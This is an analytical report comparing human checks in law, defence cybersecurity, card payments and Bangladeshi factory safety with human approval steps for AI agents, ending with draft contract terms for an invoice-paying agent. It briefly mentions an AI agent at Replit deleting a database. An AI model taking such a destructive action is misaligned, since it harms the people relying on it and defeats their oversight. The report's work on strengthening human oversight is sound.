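Large companies often give their law firms written rules, known as outside counsel guidelines, on matters such as billing, staffing and confidentiality. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, some companies added rules on generative AI. The strictest forbid a firm from using it on the client's work without written consent, while others allow it if a lawyer reviews the output.

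A consent rule mainly protects the client's secrets, because a lawyer might otherwise paste confidential documents into a tool that stores them. Once the client has agreed, the rule does nothing to make anyone read the draft. A review rule requires someone to read it, but the client will find that hard to enforce. A company with its own legal department can at least judge the finished document, which many buyers of translations can't do, but it can't easily tell whether the firm's lawyer spent two hours on it or ten minutes.

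Clients also want lower bills, and AI gives them a reason to ask. The American Bar Association, the main US lawyers' organisation, advised in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024 that lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they actually spend, including time spent reviewing an AI tool's output. If a tool drafts a motion in a few minutes and a lawyer takes three hours to check it, the checking makes up almost the whole bill, as in post-editing, and a client looking for savings will start there. Under a fixed fee, the firm has the incentive to check less, because it keeps the savings.

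The lawyer can't always give the client that saving. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to the court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. The court can punish a lawyer who didn't make that inquiry, even if the client wanted a cheaper filing.

### What happened to lawyers who didn't check

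Generative AI sometimes invents court cases that look real, and lawyers have cited them in court filings. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of the cases it cited. The airline's lawyers couldn't find several of those cases and told the court.

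LoDuca's signature was very close to an approval step, because the filing couldn't go to the court without an authorised person's name on it. He signed because he trusted a colleague, without doing the reading that the requirement was meant to ensure.

In 2025 the High Court in London heard *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, in which 18 of the 45 cases cited in the documents did not exist. The client had done the research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator and warned that guidance to lawyers about AI was not enough on its own.

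Law firms' internal rules can fail in the same way as software companies' rules. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three Butler Snow lawyers from *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prisoner's lawsuit, because two motions contained invented citations. The firm's policy required lawyers to get approval before using AI for legal research, but one of them had used ChatGPT without asking. The judge, who thought fines plainly weren't deterring lawyers, also publicly reprimanded the three and referred them to the state bar, but she did not sanction the firm.

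These cases show that lawyers who neglect their duty to check can lose money, a case or a licence, and that this threat doesn't reliably make them check. How often it fails is harder to estimate, because courts write about the filings that went wrong and nobody counts the ones where a lawyer caught the invented case in time.

Court filings are also unusually easy to check. Anyone with a legal database can find out in minutes whether a cited case exists, and the other side has a strong incentive to look. An internal memo or a draft contract has no opponent checking it, so a mistake could stay hidden for years. The lawyer may still be liable for negligence if the advice turns out badly, but the threat of punishment is probably weaker.

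### How far the comparison goes

The trades differ largely in what happens when someone skips the check. A translation client who stops paying for revision usually breaks no rule, and saves money if the text turns out fine. If it contains errors, the readers may never tell the client. A lawyer who skips the check takes a personal risk that the client can't remove, and an opponent may expose the mistake within days. In the cost model, courts raise the loss the checker faces, while the translation market mostly lowers what the checker earns.

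Clients who can't read the translation also learn less from experience. A buyer of an invoice agent will notice a missing $20,000 sooner than a manufacturer will notice that its Finnish manual is clumsy. Some Quebec translators said clients had come back to them after a bad experience with AI, but many others hadn't seen this or weren't sure.

Translation and legal work are imperfect guides to AI agents because reviewers in both fields mostly check finished text. A post-editor can work through a document in any order and correct the text directly, while someone approving an agent's actions often sees them one at a time. A bad translation is also usually easier to fix than a mistaken payment by an agent.

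A lawyer's signature on a court filing is the closest match to an approval step for an AI agent, because a document has no effect on the case until someone files it. A lawyer might sign a few filings a week, though, while a reviewer in a finance department could face hundreds of requests. Courts can reasonably expect a lawyer to read every case cited in a brief, but a similar duty for people reviewing a busy agent's actions would probably be realistic only with risk tiering.

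## Defence and payment card security: self-reporting against outside assessment

Since the end of 2017, the US Defense Department has required contractors that hold certain sensitive information to follow a detailed cybersecurity standard. For most of that time, it largely took their word that they were following it. Like human approval, much cybersecurity work consists of small, regular tasks inside another organisation, such as installing updates and reading logs, and the buyer can't easily see whether anyone does them.

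### A rule that contractors checked themselves

A clause in US defence contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors that store "controlled unclassified information" to follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of security requirements from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. This information, such as the technical drawings for a military part, isn't classified, but the government can't make it public.

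According to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the think tank CSIS, the government relied mainly on contractors' own reports for eight years. A contractor that lacked a required control could write a plan to add it later. Ramish and Prince (2026), in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, explain that the older rules let contractors rely on such plans broadly, so a company could formally satisfy the contract clause while much of the work remained undone.

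The department's inspector general published the first major check, *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks and Systems*, in July 2019. Contractors had reported 248 cyber incidents between March 2015 and June 2018, and the defense secretary had asked for an audit. The auditors selected 26 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. Only nine of them had contracts that the auditors could evaluate, according to *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019) from NDIA, a defence industry association. The trade outlet MeriTalk, however, counts ten contractors with weaknesses.

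The missing controls were basic. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Uncontrolled Information* (2019) lists common failings in multifactor authentication (asking for a second proof of identity besides a password), strong passwords, the handling of known vulnerabilities, and removable media such as USB drives. The military services and defence agencies were also at fault. Inside Defense reported that they had no process for verifying whether companies used the controls.

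Nine or ten companies are too few to show how common the problem was across the industry. But a second review in 2022 found all ten of the research contractors it examined in violation, according to CSIS.

Most later estimates come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) covers two surveys from August, one by Kiteworks, which sells software for protecting sensitive files, and one by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services. It reports that contractors had become more confident about their security without getting better at proving it. Both firms gain business when contractors feel unprepared. Ramish and Prince, who advise contractors, also hear that many small suppliers remain far from full compliance, but they call this evidence anecdotal.

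### The move to outside assessors

The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). It announced a first version in 2019, simplified it after complaints about cost and complexity, and issued the final rule in October 2024. The programme kept the existing security standard but changed who checks compliance with it.

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Who assesses | Planned start |
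|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic federal contract information | The contractor | November 2025 |
| 2 (self) | Some controlled unclassified information | The contractor | November 2025 |
| 2 (certified) | Most controlled unclassified information | An accredited private firm | November 2026 |
| 3 | Information on high-priority programmes | The government | November 2027 |

Self-assessment was supposed to become rare among contractors handling sensitive information. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025), the department expected 35 percent of its contractors to need an outside assessment at Level 2 and only 2 percent to qualify for a Level 2 self-assessment. The outside assessors would read policies and technical records, interview employees and test some of the controls. A certificate would generally last three years. Contractors could postpone fixes for only a small set of controls,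 and would have 180 days to complete them.

The department estimated that a first outside assessment would cost a small company about $102,000. About $31,000 of this would go to the assessment firm, and most of the rest would pay for preparation and documents. Spread over three years, the $102,000 comes to $34,000 a year, or 3.4 percent of sales for a supplier that earns $1 million a year from defence work. The Small Business Administration, the federal agency that represents small firms, estimated that total costs could reach about $594,000.

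The two figures differ so much mainly because they count different things. The department left out the cost of the security itself, such as new systems and staff, on the fair grounds that contractors had been required to have those controls since 2017. An established supplier that faced a huge bill for basic security in 2026 had presumably been breaking the old clause for years.

Small suppliers had stronger complaints about who paid and when. The department declined to promise to reimburse the cost of later reassessments, so companies on fixed-price contracts must include it in their bids. A newcomer must pay for new systems and an assessment before it can win a contract. CSIS also found that large contractors increasingly demanded Level 2 from small subcontractors whose work didn't require it. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) explains that, under the rule, the duties pass down only to subcontractors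 that handle the protected information. The large contractors wanted to protect themselves in case they later had to share such information, and the check cost them little because the subcontractor paid.

### The department suspends its own requirement

The Department of War suspended outside assessments on 13 July 2026, four months before they were due to become widespread. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" for driving innovative companies out of defence work. The security standard and the self-assessments stayed in force, and the government kept the right to inspect selected contractors itself.

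A shortage of assessors also made the deadline hard to meet. By late 2025 the programme had only 92 approved assessment firms and 633 certified assessors. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, acknowledged that this wasn't enough to meet the November deadline, according to the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026). The department could have issued waivers, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had warned that relying on them would undermine the programme's purpose.

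Some offices had started to require outside assessments ahead of schedule, and the department made them stop. MeriTalk reported that a memo of 3 September directed contracting officers to remove the requirement from open solicitations and existing contracts. Programme managers could no longer insist on an assessment, even if they thought it was worth the price.

Davies said in September that the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that over half supported the pause, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. This support is unsurprising, because many of the respondents were companies that would otherwise have had to pay. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a post by a security company that relays reporting from Federal News Network, describes internal summaries of 997 responses. Some respondents complained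 about the price of assessments, but many pointed to software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and confusion over which information they had to protect. Suspending outside assessments does little about most of these problems, because companies must still meet the standard.

Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the department's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by the end of October. Hive Systems writes that the options included a narrower restart of outside assessments, but that the department hadn't approved any or set a new date.

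Even so, many contractors have carried on. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a Redspin survey in which most respondents were still working towards Level 2 certification or already had it. Redspin works in the certification business, so its survey probably reached the keener companies. Some companies may have continued because they had already spent most of the money before July. Others may be responding to large contractors that still ask for the certificate, and Ramish and Prince note that the July memo didn't explain how companies should change their subcontracts. It is too early to know whether those private demands will last for years without the government behind them, but if they do, they will be good evidence that buyers can sustain an outside check.

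The suspension is evidence against relying on a powerful buyer to keep requiring verification. Few buyers have more leverage than the Pentagon, and the harm from stolen weapons designs could fall largely on its own side. It still suspended the check when the requirement threatened to reduce its choice of suppliers and slow its purchases.

### The penalty for a false statement

With the assessors gone, the main threat to a careless contractor is the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false claims to get federal money. An employee who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Ramish and Prince think the risk to contractors may have grown since July, because more now depends on the accuracy of their own statements.

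Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* cites two recent settlements, $4.6 million by MORSE Corp and $875,000 by Georgia Tech Research Corporation. It stresses that a company is liable for a false certification even if no one ever breaks into its systems. This makes the law unusually useful for enforcing a precaution, because most liability rules apply only after harm, when a company may already have skipped the precaution for years without consequence.

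The MORSE case also shows how wrong a self-assessment can be. In January 2021 the company reported a score of 104 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. In July 2022 its consultant told it that the true score was −142. MORSE corrected its report only in June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. Georgia Tech settled before any court ruled on allegations that a research lab had gone without antivirus software and that the score Georgia Tech submitted did not describe its real systems.

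Whistleblowers brought both cases, so the threat depends heavily on an insider who knows the rules and is willing to sue. If a company could save $594,000 by neglecting its security and would pay $4.6 million if caught, it would come out ahead on average as long as the chance of getting caught was below about 13 percent, leaving aside legal fees and lost contracts. The chance may well be lower than that at a small firm with one overworked IT manager.

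The same law could presumably apply to a vendor that told a federal agency a person approved every action of its AI agent when nobody did. It would be much harder to use against a vendor whose reviewers clicked "approve" without reading, because the vendor's statement might be literally true.

### Card networks and their contracts

In payment card security, a private body with even more leverage sets the rule. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies require shops that accept their cards to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. A shop agrees to this in its contract with the bank that processes its card payments. The largest merchants must pass a formal assessment every year, usually by an outside assessor, while small ones assess themselves by questionnaire.

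The card networks can charge a bank when one of its merchants fails to comply, and the bank can pass the charge on to the merchant. In the worst case, the merchant can no longer take cards. These penalties are mostly contractual, although a few US states, including Nevada, have written the standard into law.

The first version of the standard dates from 2004, so this private requirement has lasted for more than two decades. The networks have an advantage that ordinary buyers lack, because a shop can't escape the rule by finding another customer, and its competitors can't undercut it by refusing to comply, since they need to take cards too. Shops also pay for the checks, whereas the Pentagon pays part of its contractors' costs through higher bids. Banks and card companies bear some of the losses from stolen card numbers, so they have their own reason to keep the rule in force.

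Few buyers of AI agents are in this position, because their competitors can use agents without human approval steps and their vendors can sell to those competitors instead.

### Between one assessment and the next

An outside assessor can catch a self-report that is plainly wrong, as MORSE's was. The contractors in the inspector general's audits had agreed to the security clause too, and their failings came to light only when someone from outside checked. A coming assessment also gives a company a deadline for fixing problems. These are large gains over self-attestation, and the Pentagon did not dispute them when it gave its reasons for the suspension.

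But an assessment mostly gives the buyer information about the period around the visit. An assessor who spent one working week at a company every three years would see less than 1 percent of its working days, and the company would know which ones. Some controls last well between visits, such as encryption, which tends to stay on once installed. Others depend on people repeating a dull task every day, and a company can prepare its logs and staff for the visit and become less careful afterwards.

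The US retailer Target passed its payment card assessment in September 2013. Within about three months, thieves had taken some 40 million card numbers from its systems. Target had recently installed software that detected the attack and raised alarms, but the security staff did not act on them in time. An assessor could have confirmed that the software worked and that someone was assigned to read its warnings, but not whether that person would take the right warning seriously on a busy day in late November.

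Davies makes a similar criticism of CMMC, calling compliance "a point-in-time check" when security needs continuous attention. She is right about the limitation, but for now the department has fallen back on self-assessments, which have the same weakness and are easier to get wrong. More frequent tests, like the quarterly ones behind the AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents, shorten the time between checks. As with Vandenbergh's oil tankers, they work better on equipment than on conduct. An invoice agent that stops before paying a new supplier on the day of the test will probably still do so a month later, but the person reviewing the payment may no longer be checking carefully by that afternoon.

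## Bangladeshi garment factories: safety inspections required by clothing brands

Since 2013, many large clothing brands have required their suppliers in Bangladesh to accept independent safety inspections and repair the hazards inspectors find. Competing brands agreed on this requirement after a factory building collapse killed more than 1,100 people. It is still in force, although most of the factories have not finished the first round of repairs.

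### Audits before the collapse

Brands already had codes of conduct for suppliers and paid auditing firms to check compliance. These "social audits" mostly covered working conditions, such as hours and child labour. Many factories had never had a visit from a qualified safety expert, according to Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building* (2020).

In April 2013, workers saw cracks in the walls of Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building outside Dhaka that housed five garment factories. They raised the alarm but were told the building was safe, according to *Thirteen years on* by the union federation IndustriALL. The building collapsed the next day, killing at least 1,134 people.

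Auditors had checked two of the factories against a standard run by the business association amfori, according to Human Rights Watch's *Decade After Rana Plaza, Safety Flaws Persist* (2023). The German firm TÜV Rheinland had audited one of them, Phantom Apparel. Human Rights Watch (2018) reported that TÜV later said the audit system did not cover fire and building safety. But ECCHR, a human rights group that brought a complaint over the audit, points out in *More for show than safety* that the auditors still described the building's construction quality as good. They also failed to report child labour, which the audit was meant to detect.

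A brand reading that report could have felt reassured about something the auditors never examined. Buyers of AI agents could likewise assume that an AIUC-1 certificate means an agent has human approval steps, which the certificate doesn't require.

Labour groups had proposed a binding safety agreement before the Rana Plaza building collapsed. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, Gap contributed to the text but refused to sign it in October 2012 and kept its own monitoring. Large numbers of brands accepted such an agreement only after the collapse.

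### What the Accord required

Brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh in May 2013. About 40 companies joined at first, and 220 had joined by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. Each brand had to make its suppliers complete repairs by set deadlines, and had to stop buying from any that refused. It also had to help suppliers afford the work through higher prices, cheap loans or direct payments.

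The Bangladesh Accord's 2013 agreement, the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*, called for a safety inspector who wasn't employed by any company, union or factory, so a brand couldn't pick a lenient auditor for its own suppliers. The trade outlet Just Style reported that the Accord also published each factory's progress and a list of suppliers that had failed to comply. A journalist or a worker could look up whether a factory was behind on its repairs. Outsiders have no comparable way to check the approval steps in a company's AI agents.

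Unions could also take a brand to arbitration, as IndustriALL and another global federation, UNI, did with two brands in 2016. According to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*, the disputes were over whether the brands had required suppliers to meet the deadlines and had agreed to commercial terms that let them afford the repairs.

Both brands settled. One agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund for workers, IndustriALL reported. The repair money comes to at most about $13,000 per factory. The arbitrators closed both cases in July 2018, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). Because of the settlements, they never decided how much a brand must pay its suppliers to make repairs affordable. They also kept the brands' names secret,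 which spared the companies most of the bad publicity.

Even so, the arbitration clause let someone outside the purchase act against a buyer that ignored its own requirement. In most of the AI contracts described earlier, only the vendor and the buyer can enforce the terms, and both may prefer not to.

### The Alliance and joint suspension

Boudreau explains in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* that several American retailers refused to sign the Accord because unions were parties to it and its arbitration was binding. They formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. Its 29 members, mostly North American, included Walmart, Target and Gap. The Alliance covered 600 to 700 factories at a time, with about 1.2 million workers.

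A factory that failed to make progress lost its orders from every member at once. The Alliance suspended 179 factories over its five and a half years.

If only one brand insists on new fire doors, the factory may raise its prices or give its capacity to a less demanding customer, and a rival brand gets cheaper shirts. Joint suspension eases this problem because a rival that has agreed to the same rule gains much less by ignoring the hazard. In the earlier cost model, a buyer might drop approvals because competitors had already dropped them. An agreement among competitors removes part of that pressure.

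Many buyers and factories stayed outside both schemes. The Financial Express' *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy* puts the number of factories that no scheme inspected at 800 to 1,000. A suspended factory could presumably still look for work from buyers who didn't ask about safety.

The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, as its members had agreed at the start, and 22 of the 29 members joined a successor called Nirapon. The Alliance's record shows that brands can punish suppliers without unions or binding arbitration. But unlike the Accord, the Alliance gave unions no way to hold the brands to their promises.

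### An experiment with safety committees

An approval step needs someone's attention every day, unlike a fire door, which is installed once. Boudreau, an economist at Columbia University, studied a requirement more like an approval step in an experiment published in *Econometrica* in 2024.

After Rana Plaza, Bangladesh required factories with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee of workers and managers. Owners resisted, and the government took more than two years to publish the detailed rules and then did little to enforce them. The Alliance decided to enforce the law itself and did so in stages, which let Boudreau choose at random which of 84 factories went first.

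Committees in the first group of 41 factories took a short training course and drew up a schedule of required activities. For six months they had to send the Alliance proof within two or three days of each activity. The Alliance checked by phone, email and some site visits, and a factory that repeatedly failed to send proof risked suspension. The other 43 factories joined the programme after the study.

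Four factories dropped out. About five months after the first visit, 56 percent of the committees in the first group had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15 percent in the other group. An overall index of compliance rose modestly, by 0.22 standard deviations (a unit based on how much factories normally differ). A broader index of physical safety and awareness rose by about 0.16. Visits to the factories' medical clinics fell by about 15 percent, but that result is less certain because only 62 factories had usable records.

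The programme didn't detectably reduce production. Most estimates of the early effect on productivity were slightly positive, and Boudreau could rule out a fall of more than about 3 percent. Wages, employment and export prices didn't change measurably either. But paying a person to review thousands of an agent's actions costs much more than running committees that meet a few times a year.

A few months after the close monitoring ended, the gain in compliance had lasted, but the gain in safety had roughly halved and was no longer statistically significant. The factories were still under the Alliance's general monitoring, so the study doesn't show what they would have done without any monitoring. Nearly all of the early improvement in compliance came from factories that were already better managed.

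Boudreau also compared the Alliance's records with what her own team found. Of the 36 factories that had started the programme by the second visit, 13 had committees that had never done a risk assessment, although the Alliance's records showed that all 13 had. In a couple of cases the factory had falsified the document, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. At one factory in the comparison group, the committee consisted entirely of managers. The factory later gave the researchers the names of worker members, who turned out to be taking part on management's instructions.

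More than a third of the records were wrong, even though the factories knew that the Alliance might visit and could suspend them. Boudreau's team found the problem only by visiting the factories and interviewing people. A company that relies on a log of approvals could be misled in the same way.

### The handover to a Bangladeshi body

Factory owners objected to foreign brands and unions deciding which factories could export, and fought the Accord in court. In February 2019, investors with more than $3 trillion in assets urged the government to let the Accord stay until it could hand over its work safely, according to Just Style's *Rana Plaza six years on* (2019). The Accord reached a deal with the owners' association, BGMEA, that year and left Bangladesh in 2020.

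The RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council took over the Bangladesh Accord's staff and inspections on 1 June 2020. Brands, factory owners and unions each have six seats on its board, and brands and owners split its running costs. This arrangement addresses the complaint about foreign control, but it also means owners help run and fund the body that inspects their factories.

Repairs then stalled. More than 1,000 factories were behind schedule on repairs when the Accord left, and 1,039 still had not finished them over a year and a half later, according to The Daily Star's *Not much done since Accord left*. Unions blamed the council's lack of legal power over brands, but the pandemic is at least as good an explanation, because lockdowns repeatedly halted inspections. In its first year the council completed only 10 of 100 planned boiler inspections.

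In January 2022, fire destroyed much of Zaheen Knitwear, a factory that was still eligible to supply major brands. Inspectors had told the factory in 2016 to install fire doors, a new alarm system and a standpipe, which supplies water to firefighters' hoses. It had completed none of this work when the fire broke out. The fire happened on a day off, and nobody was reported hurt. The factory had already missed its deadlines for years while the Accord was in charge, so the handover was not the only cause of the delay.

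Brands and unions signed the new International Accord in 2021. It kept the brands' legally enforceable duties, including the duty to stop buying from factories that refuse to operate safely, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh campaigners and labour activists celebrate new accord*. BGMEA replied that foreign agreements had no force in Bangladesh where they contradicted the country's laws. This objection probably matters less than it seems, because a brand doesn't need a Bangladeshi court's permission to stop placing orders.

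The new agreement started with 77 brands and had 300 by September 2026, the most so far, though it now also covers Pakistan. The International Accord says the 2023 renewal lasts three years and then continues automatically for three more. IndustriALL wrote in April 2026 that the agreement ran until the end of the year, and worried that brands might use the coming talks to weaken it.

The government can also stop an unsafe factory from producing for anyone, whereas a brand can only withdraw its own orders. In July 2026, government inspectors halted production at three such factories (Singsit, 2026, *DIFE halts production at three garment factories over safety concerns*).

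### Repairs after 13 years

By June 2026, inspectors had found 156,325 hazards in the 1,773 factories then covered, 95,912 of them on first visits. They had verified that 81 percent were fixed, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026).

Far fewer factories have finished all their repairs. The Financial Express reported around the April 2026 anniversary that 665 of about 1,800 had corrected every hazard found in their first inspection. That was only 19 more than the 646 counted in the RMG Sustainability Council's *Monthly Report June 2025* (2025). New factories keep joining, which holds the share down. But Zaheen had also completed most of its repairs, and it still lacked the ones it needed in a fire.

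### Who paid

Brands paid for the Accord's inspections, and factory owners paid for most of the repairs. Mohammad Hatem, who leads the knitwear makers' association and sits on the council's board, told The Financial Express that inspectors kept adding new demands, even after five audits. His factory had fixed 96 percent of its original hazards in 2016. He says he spent $96,000 installing a pump, and inspectors then asked for another change. He calls some of the remaining demands illogical, including one for sprinklers in a building two feet over the height limit.

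Hatem also complained that one of the largest knitwear groups got no orders from its buyer for more than a year because it had not completed its audits. If he is right, factories can still lose business over incomplete audits.

Brands promised to pay prices that would support safe factories, but they negotiate those prices privately, so outsiders can see whether a factory has a fire door but not whether the brand paid enough to cover its cost.

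Evidence on workers' pay is mixed. Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, compared garment workers with other workers, in the main export districts and elsewhere, before and after the collapse. Working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations, and wages rose by about 10 percent. The wage increase includes the effect of a higher minimum wage, so it can't all be attributed to the inspections. An earlier version of the paper found that women's wages were down 20 percent by 2016. It used a different comparison group, described in a column on VoxEU, and the estimated effect on wages evidently depends heavily on which group is used.

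Some companies moved production out of Bangladesh after the collapse, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Bangladesh’s garment workers and the problem of unintended consequences*. But the safety agreement for Bangladesh had 248 brands in September 2026, more than the Accord had in 2015, so the inspection requirement hasn't driven buyers away in general.

### What carries over to AI agents

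Companies that buy AI agents could copy the joint suspension. For example, a group of large customers could agree to stop buying from any vendor whose agent pays a new supplier without human approval. The GovAI Coalition already brings public agencies together, but it doesn't coordinate boycotts.

The brands acted together under unusual pressure after more than a thousand people died in one building, and unions and campaigners had a proposal ready. Harm from office agents will more often be small losses spread across many people, who may never learn that an agent was involved. A large, visible failure might still create pressure to act, as the deleted database did at Replit.

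Factory hazards are also easier to inspect than a reviewer's attention. An engineer can see a blocked exit, and a new staircase will still be there at the next inspection, whereas attention is hard to observe and can lapse. The false records described in Boudreau's study are therefore a better guide to whether buyer demand can keep reviewers attentive than the 81 percent repair rate.

Finally, the brands were checking other companies' factories, whereas the person who approves an agent's actions often works for the buyer. A coalition of buyers could make vendors build the approval step, but each member would still have to make its own staff use it. The Accord let unions bring claims against buyers that didn't meet their obligations. The people whose bank details an invoice agent handles have no such organisation and aren't parties to the contract.

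## How a purchase contract can keep an approval step working

A purchase contract can require an AI agent to stop for approval and can protect the conditions a reviewer needs to judge each request properly. Several organisations have published model terms on human oversight that buyers can copy, but most deal with the software and leave arrangements for the reviewer to the buyer.

### What existing model terms require

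The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a working document for public buyers, not an official position. Its oversight duties for vendors, such as providing a stop button, closely follow those in the AI Act and don't require the system to wait for permission. An optional clause commits the vendor to any further oversight measures the buyer lists in an annex, but the annex is blank, so a buyer that wants approval before payment has to write that requirement itself.

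The EU clauses are stronger on testing. The vendor must test the system against fixed thresholds before delivery, in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks. The buyer may audit the vendor once a year or after a "substantial modification", and may publish the findings. A modification counts as substantial only if the vendor had not planned for it in its original assessment, so a routine model update might not trigger an audit.

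An invoice agent probably wouldn't come under these terms. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* page also offers a light version for AI that isn't high-risk. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells expected most public purchases of AI to use the light version.

The Society for Computers & Law, a UK association for technology lawyers, wrote two versions of its *Artificial Intelligence Contractual Clauses* (2023) for commercial contracts. The version that favours the customer requires a "circuit-breaker" that stops the system immediately. It can also oblige the vendor to restore an earlier version of the system on request, and it forbids updates that reduce its features. An update that removed an approval step would presumably break that last term. The version that favours the vendor lets the vendor update the system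 without notice and decide whether to keep logs.

The customer's version also has an optional penalty for missing records. If the vendor fails to keep the required logs, a court would presume the facts the missing logs were needed to prove, unless the vendor showed otherwise. For example, if an agent paid a fraudster and there was no record of an approval, the buyer would not have to prove that the agent skipped the approval step, but would still have to prove its loss and what caused it.

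A later supplement, the Society for Computers & Law's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), adds a warranty that people can effectively oversee the system. According to its drafting notes, the vendor can build the oversight measures or the customer can carry them out, so the parties need to agree who does what.

Sanchez-Graells, in *More model contractual AI clauses*, objects that many of the 2023 duties depend on "Good Industry Practice", a term the parties must define for themselves. A vendor could accept the customer's wording and then weaken it through the definition. This is a good reason for the contract to name specific actions, such as "stop before paying a new supplier", which don't depend on a definition of good practice.

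The GovAI Coalition wrote a standard vendor agreement to give public agencies "more teeth on AI-specific issues" than their ordinary contracts do. The coalition's disclosure form, the *FactSheet for AI Systems*, may be more useful for approvals because it asks vendors to describe every configuration option and default setting. A buyer would learn from an honest answer whether approvals are on by default. But vendors often left out important details elsewhere on the form, so a buyer should check the answer against the product.

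The closest match to an approval step is in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, a Finnish research paper by Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026). They propose a taxonomy with five parts: transparency, human control, users' competence and mental load, accountability, and predictable behaviour. Buyers would specify which decisions need a person's authorisation, who holds which control rights, and how they approve model updates. Buyers would also limit the mental burden on users when time is short. Abbasi and colleagues warn that a poor screen or too little time can make an oversight feature unusable. They derived the taxonomy from earlier literature, and nobody has yet tested it in a real purchase.

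| Model terms | What the vendor must provide | What the buyer must do | What the buyer can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU clauses for high-risk AI | Override, stop button, logs | Write any approval requirement into the annex | The system before delivery, then by yearly audit |
| Society for Computers & Law, customer's version | Circuit-breaker, earlier versions, logs | Set out when the system must stop and what it must record | The system on acceptance and during use |
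| GovAI Coalition's FactSheet | A description of options and defaults | Check the answers and ask for more | Whether the product matches the form |
| Finnish taxonomy | Authorisation points, override, logs, control rights by role | Choose the decisions and the people | Realistic scenarios with typical users |

Australia's government clauses cover staff in slightly more detail. According to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025), they set requirements for the vendor's oversight staff and list the guidance that the vendor must give the buyer's staff. Vendors must also keep records of human oversight, according to the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2025). Those records would help an auditor, though Boudreau's study of Bangladeshi safety committees showed how wrong such records can be.

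### A worked requirement for an invoice agent

The draft below covers an agent that pays invoices. The amounts and time limits are only examples.

| Element | Draft requirement | Tried or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Payments that need approval | The agent stops before it pays a new supplier, uses bank details that changed in the past 60 days, or pays more than $10,000. | Tried in part: Microsoft's agent waits for approval of new suppliers |
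| Who may approve | Only named accounts staff who did not order the goods. If nobody answers, the agent does not pay. | Separating these jobs is common in accounting |
| What the reviewer sees | The invoice, the supplier's record, the old and new bank details side by side, and the source of any change. | Proposed; a small experiment with a clearer display found little benefit |
| Limit on requests | No reviewer receives more than 30 an hour. The rest wait or go to another reviewer. | Proposed; the support comes from a simulation |
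| Who may change the settings | Two people together, one from outside the accounts team. The software tells internal audit about every change. | Central control tried; automatic notice proposed |
| Log | What the reviewer saw, who decided, how long they took, and every change of settings. | Activity logs tried; recording review time proposed |
| Model updates | 30 days' notice, and the old version stays available until the new one passes the buyer's tests. | Proposed; an early GSA draft had a similar overlap |

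Several of these rules bind the buyer's own staff, whom a contract with the vendor can't normally control, so the draft requires the software to enforce them. If an unauthorised manager clicks "approve", the agent doesn't pay, and an accounts team in a hurry can't turn off the approval step on its own. Senior managers could still agree with the vendor to remove these controls, but they would have to amend the contract, which would leave a record.

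The hourly limit gives a reviewer two minutes per request, which costs $1.50 at $45 an hour. Reviewing the riskiest 500 payments a month would therefore take about 17 hours and cost $750. In the cost model, the buyer saved $2,700 a month by reviewing the improved agent's riskiest actions, so the slower pace would still be worth paying for if it kept the catch rate at 60 percent.

Requests will sometimes pile up. If 200 arrived on one day, a single reviewer would need nearly seven hours to clear them. Most invoices can wait a day, but the buyer should train a second reviewer in advance, or somebody will ask for an exemption from approval during the first busy week.

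### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Planted errors can show whether reviewers compare the bank details, which a log can't show. An internal auditor, or someone else outside the accounts team, adds false payment requests to the genuine ones and counts how many the reviewers refuse. A false request might be a copy of a real supplier's invoice with two digits of the account number changed.

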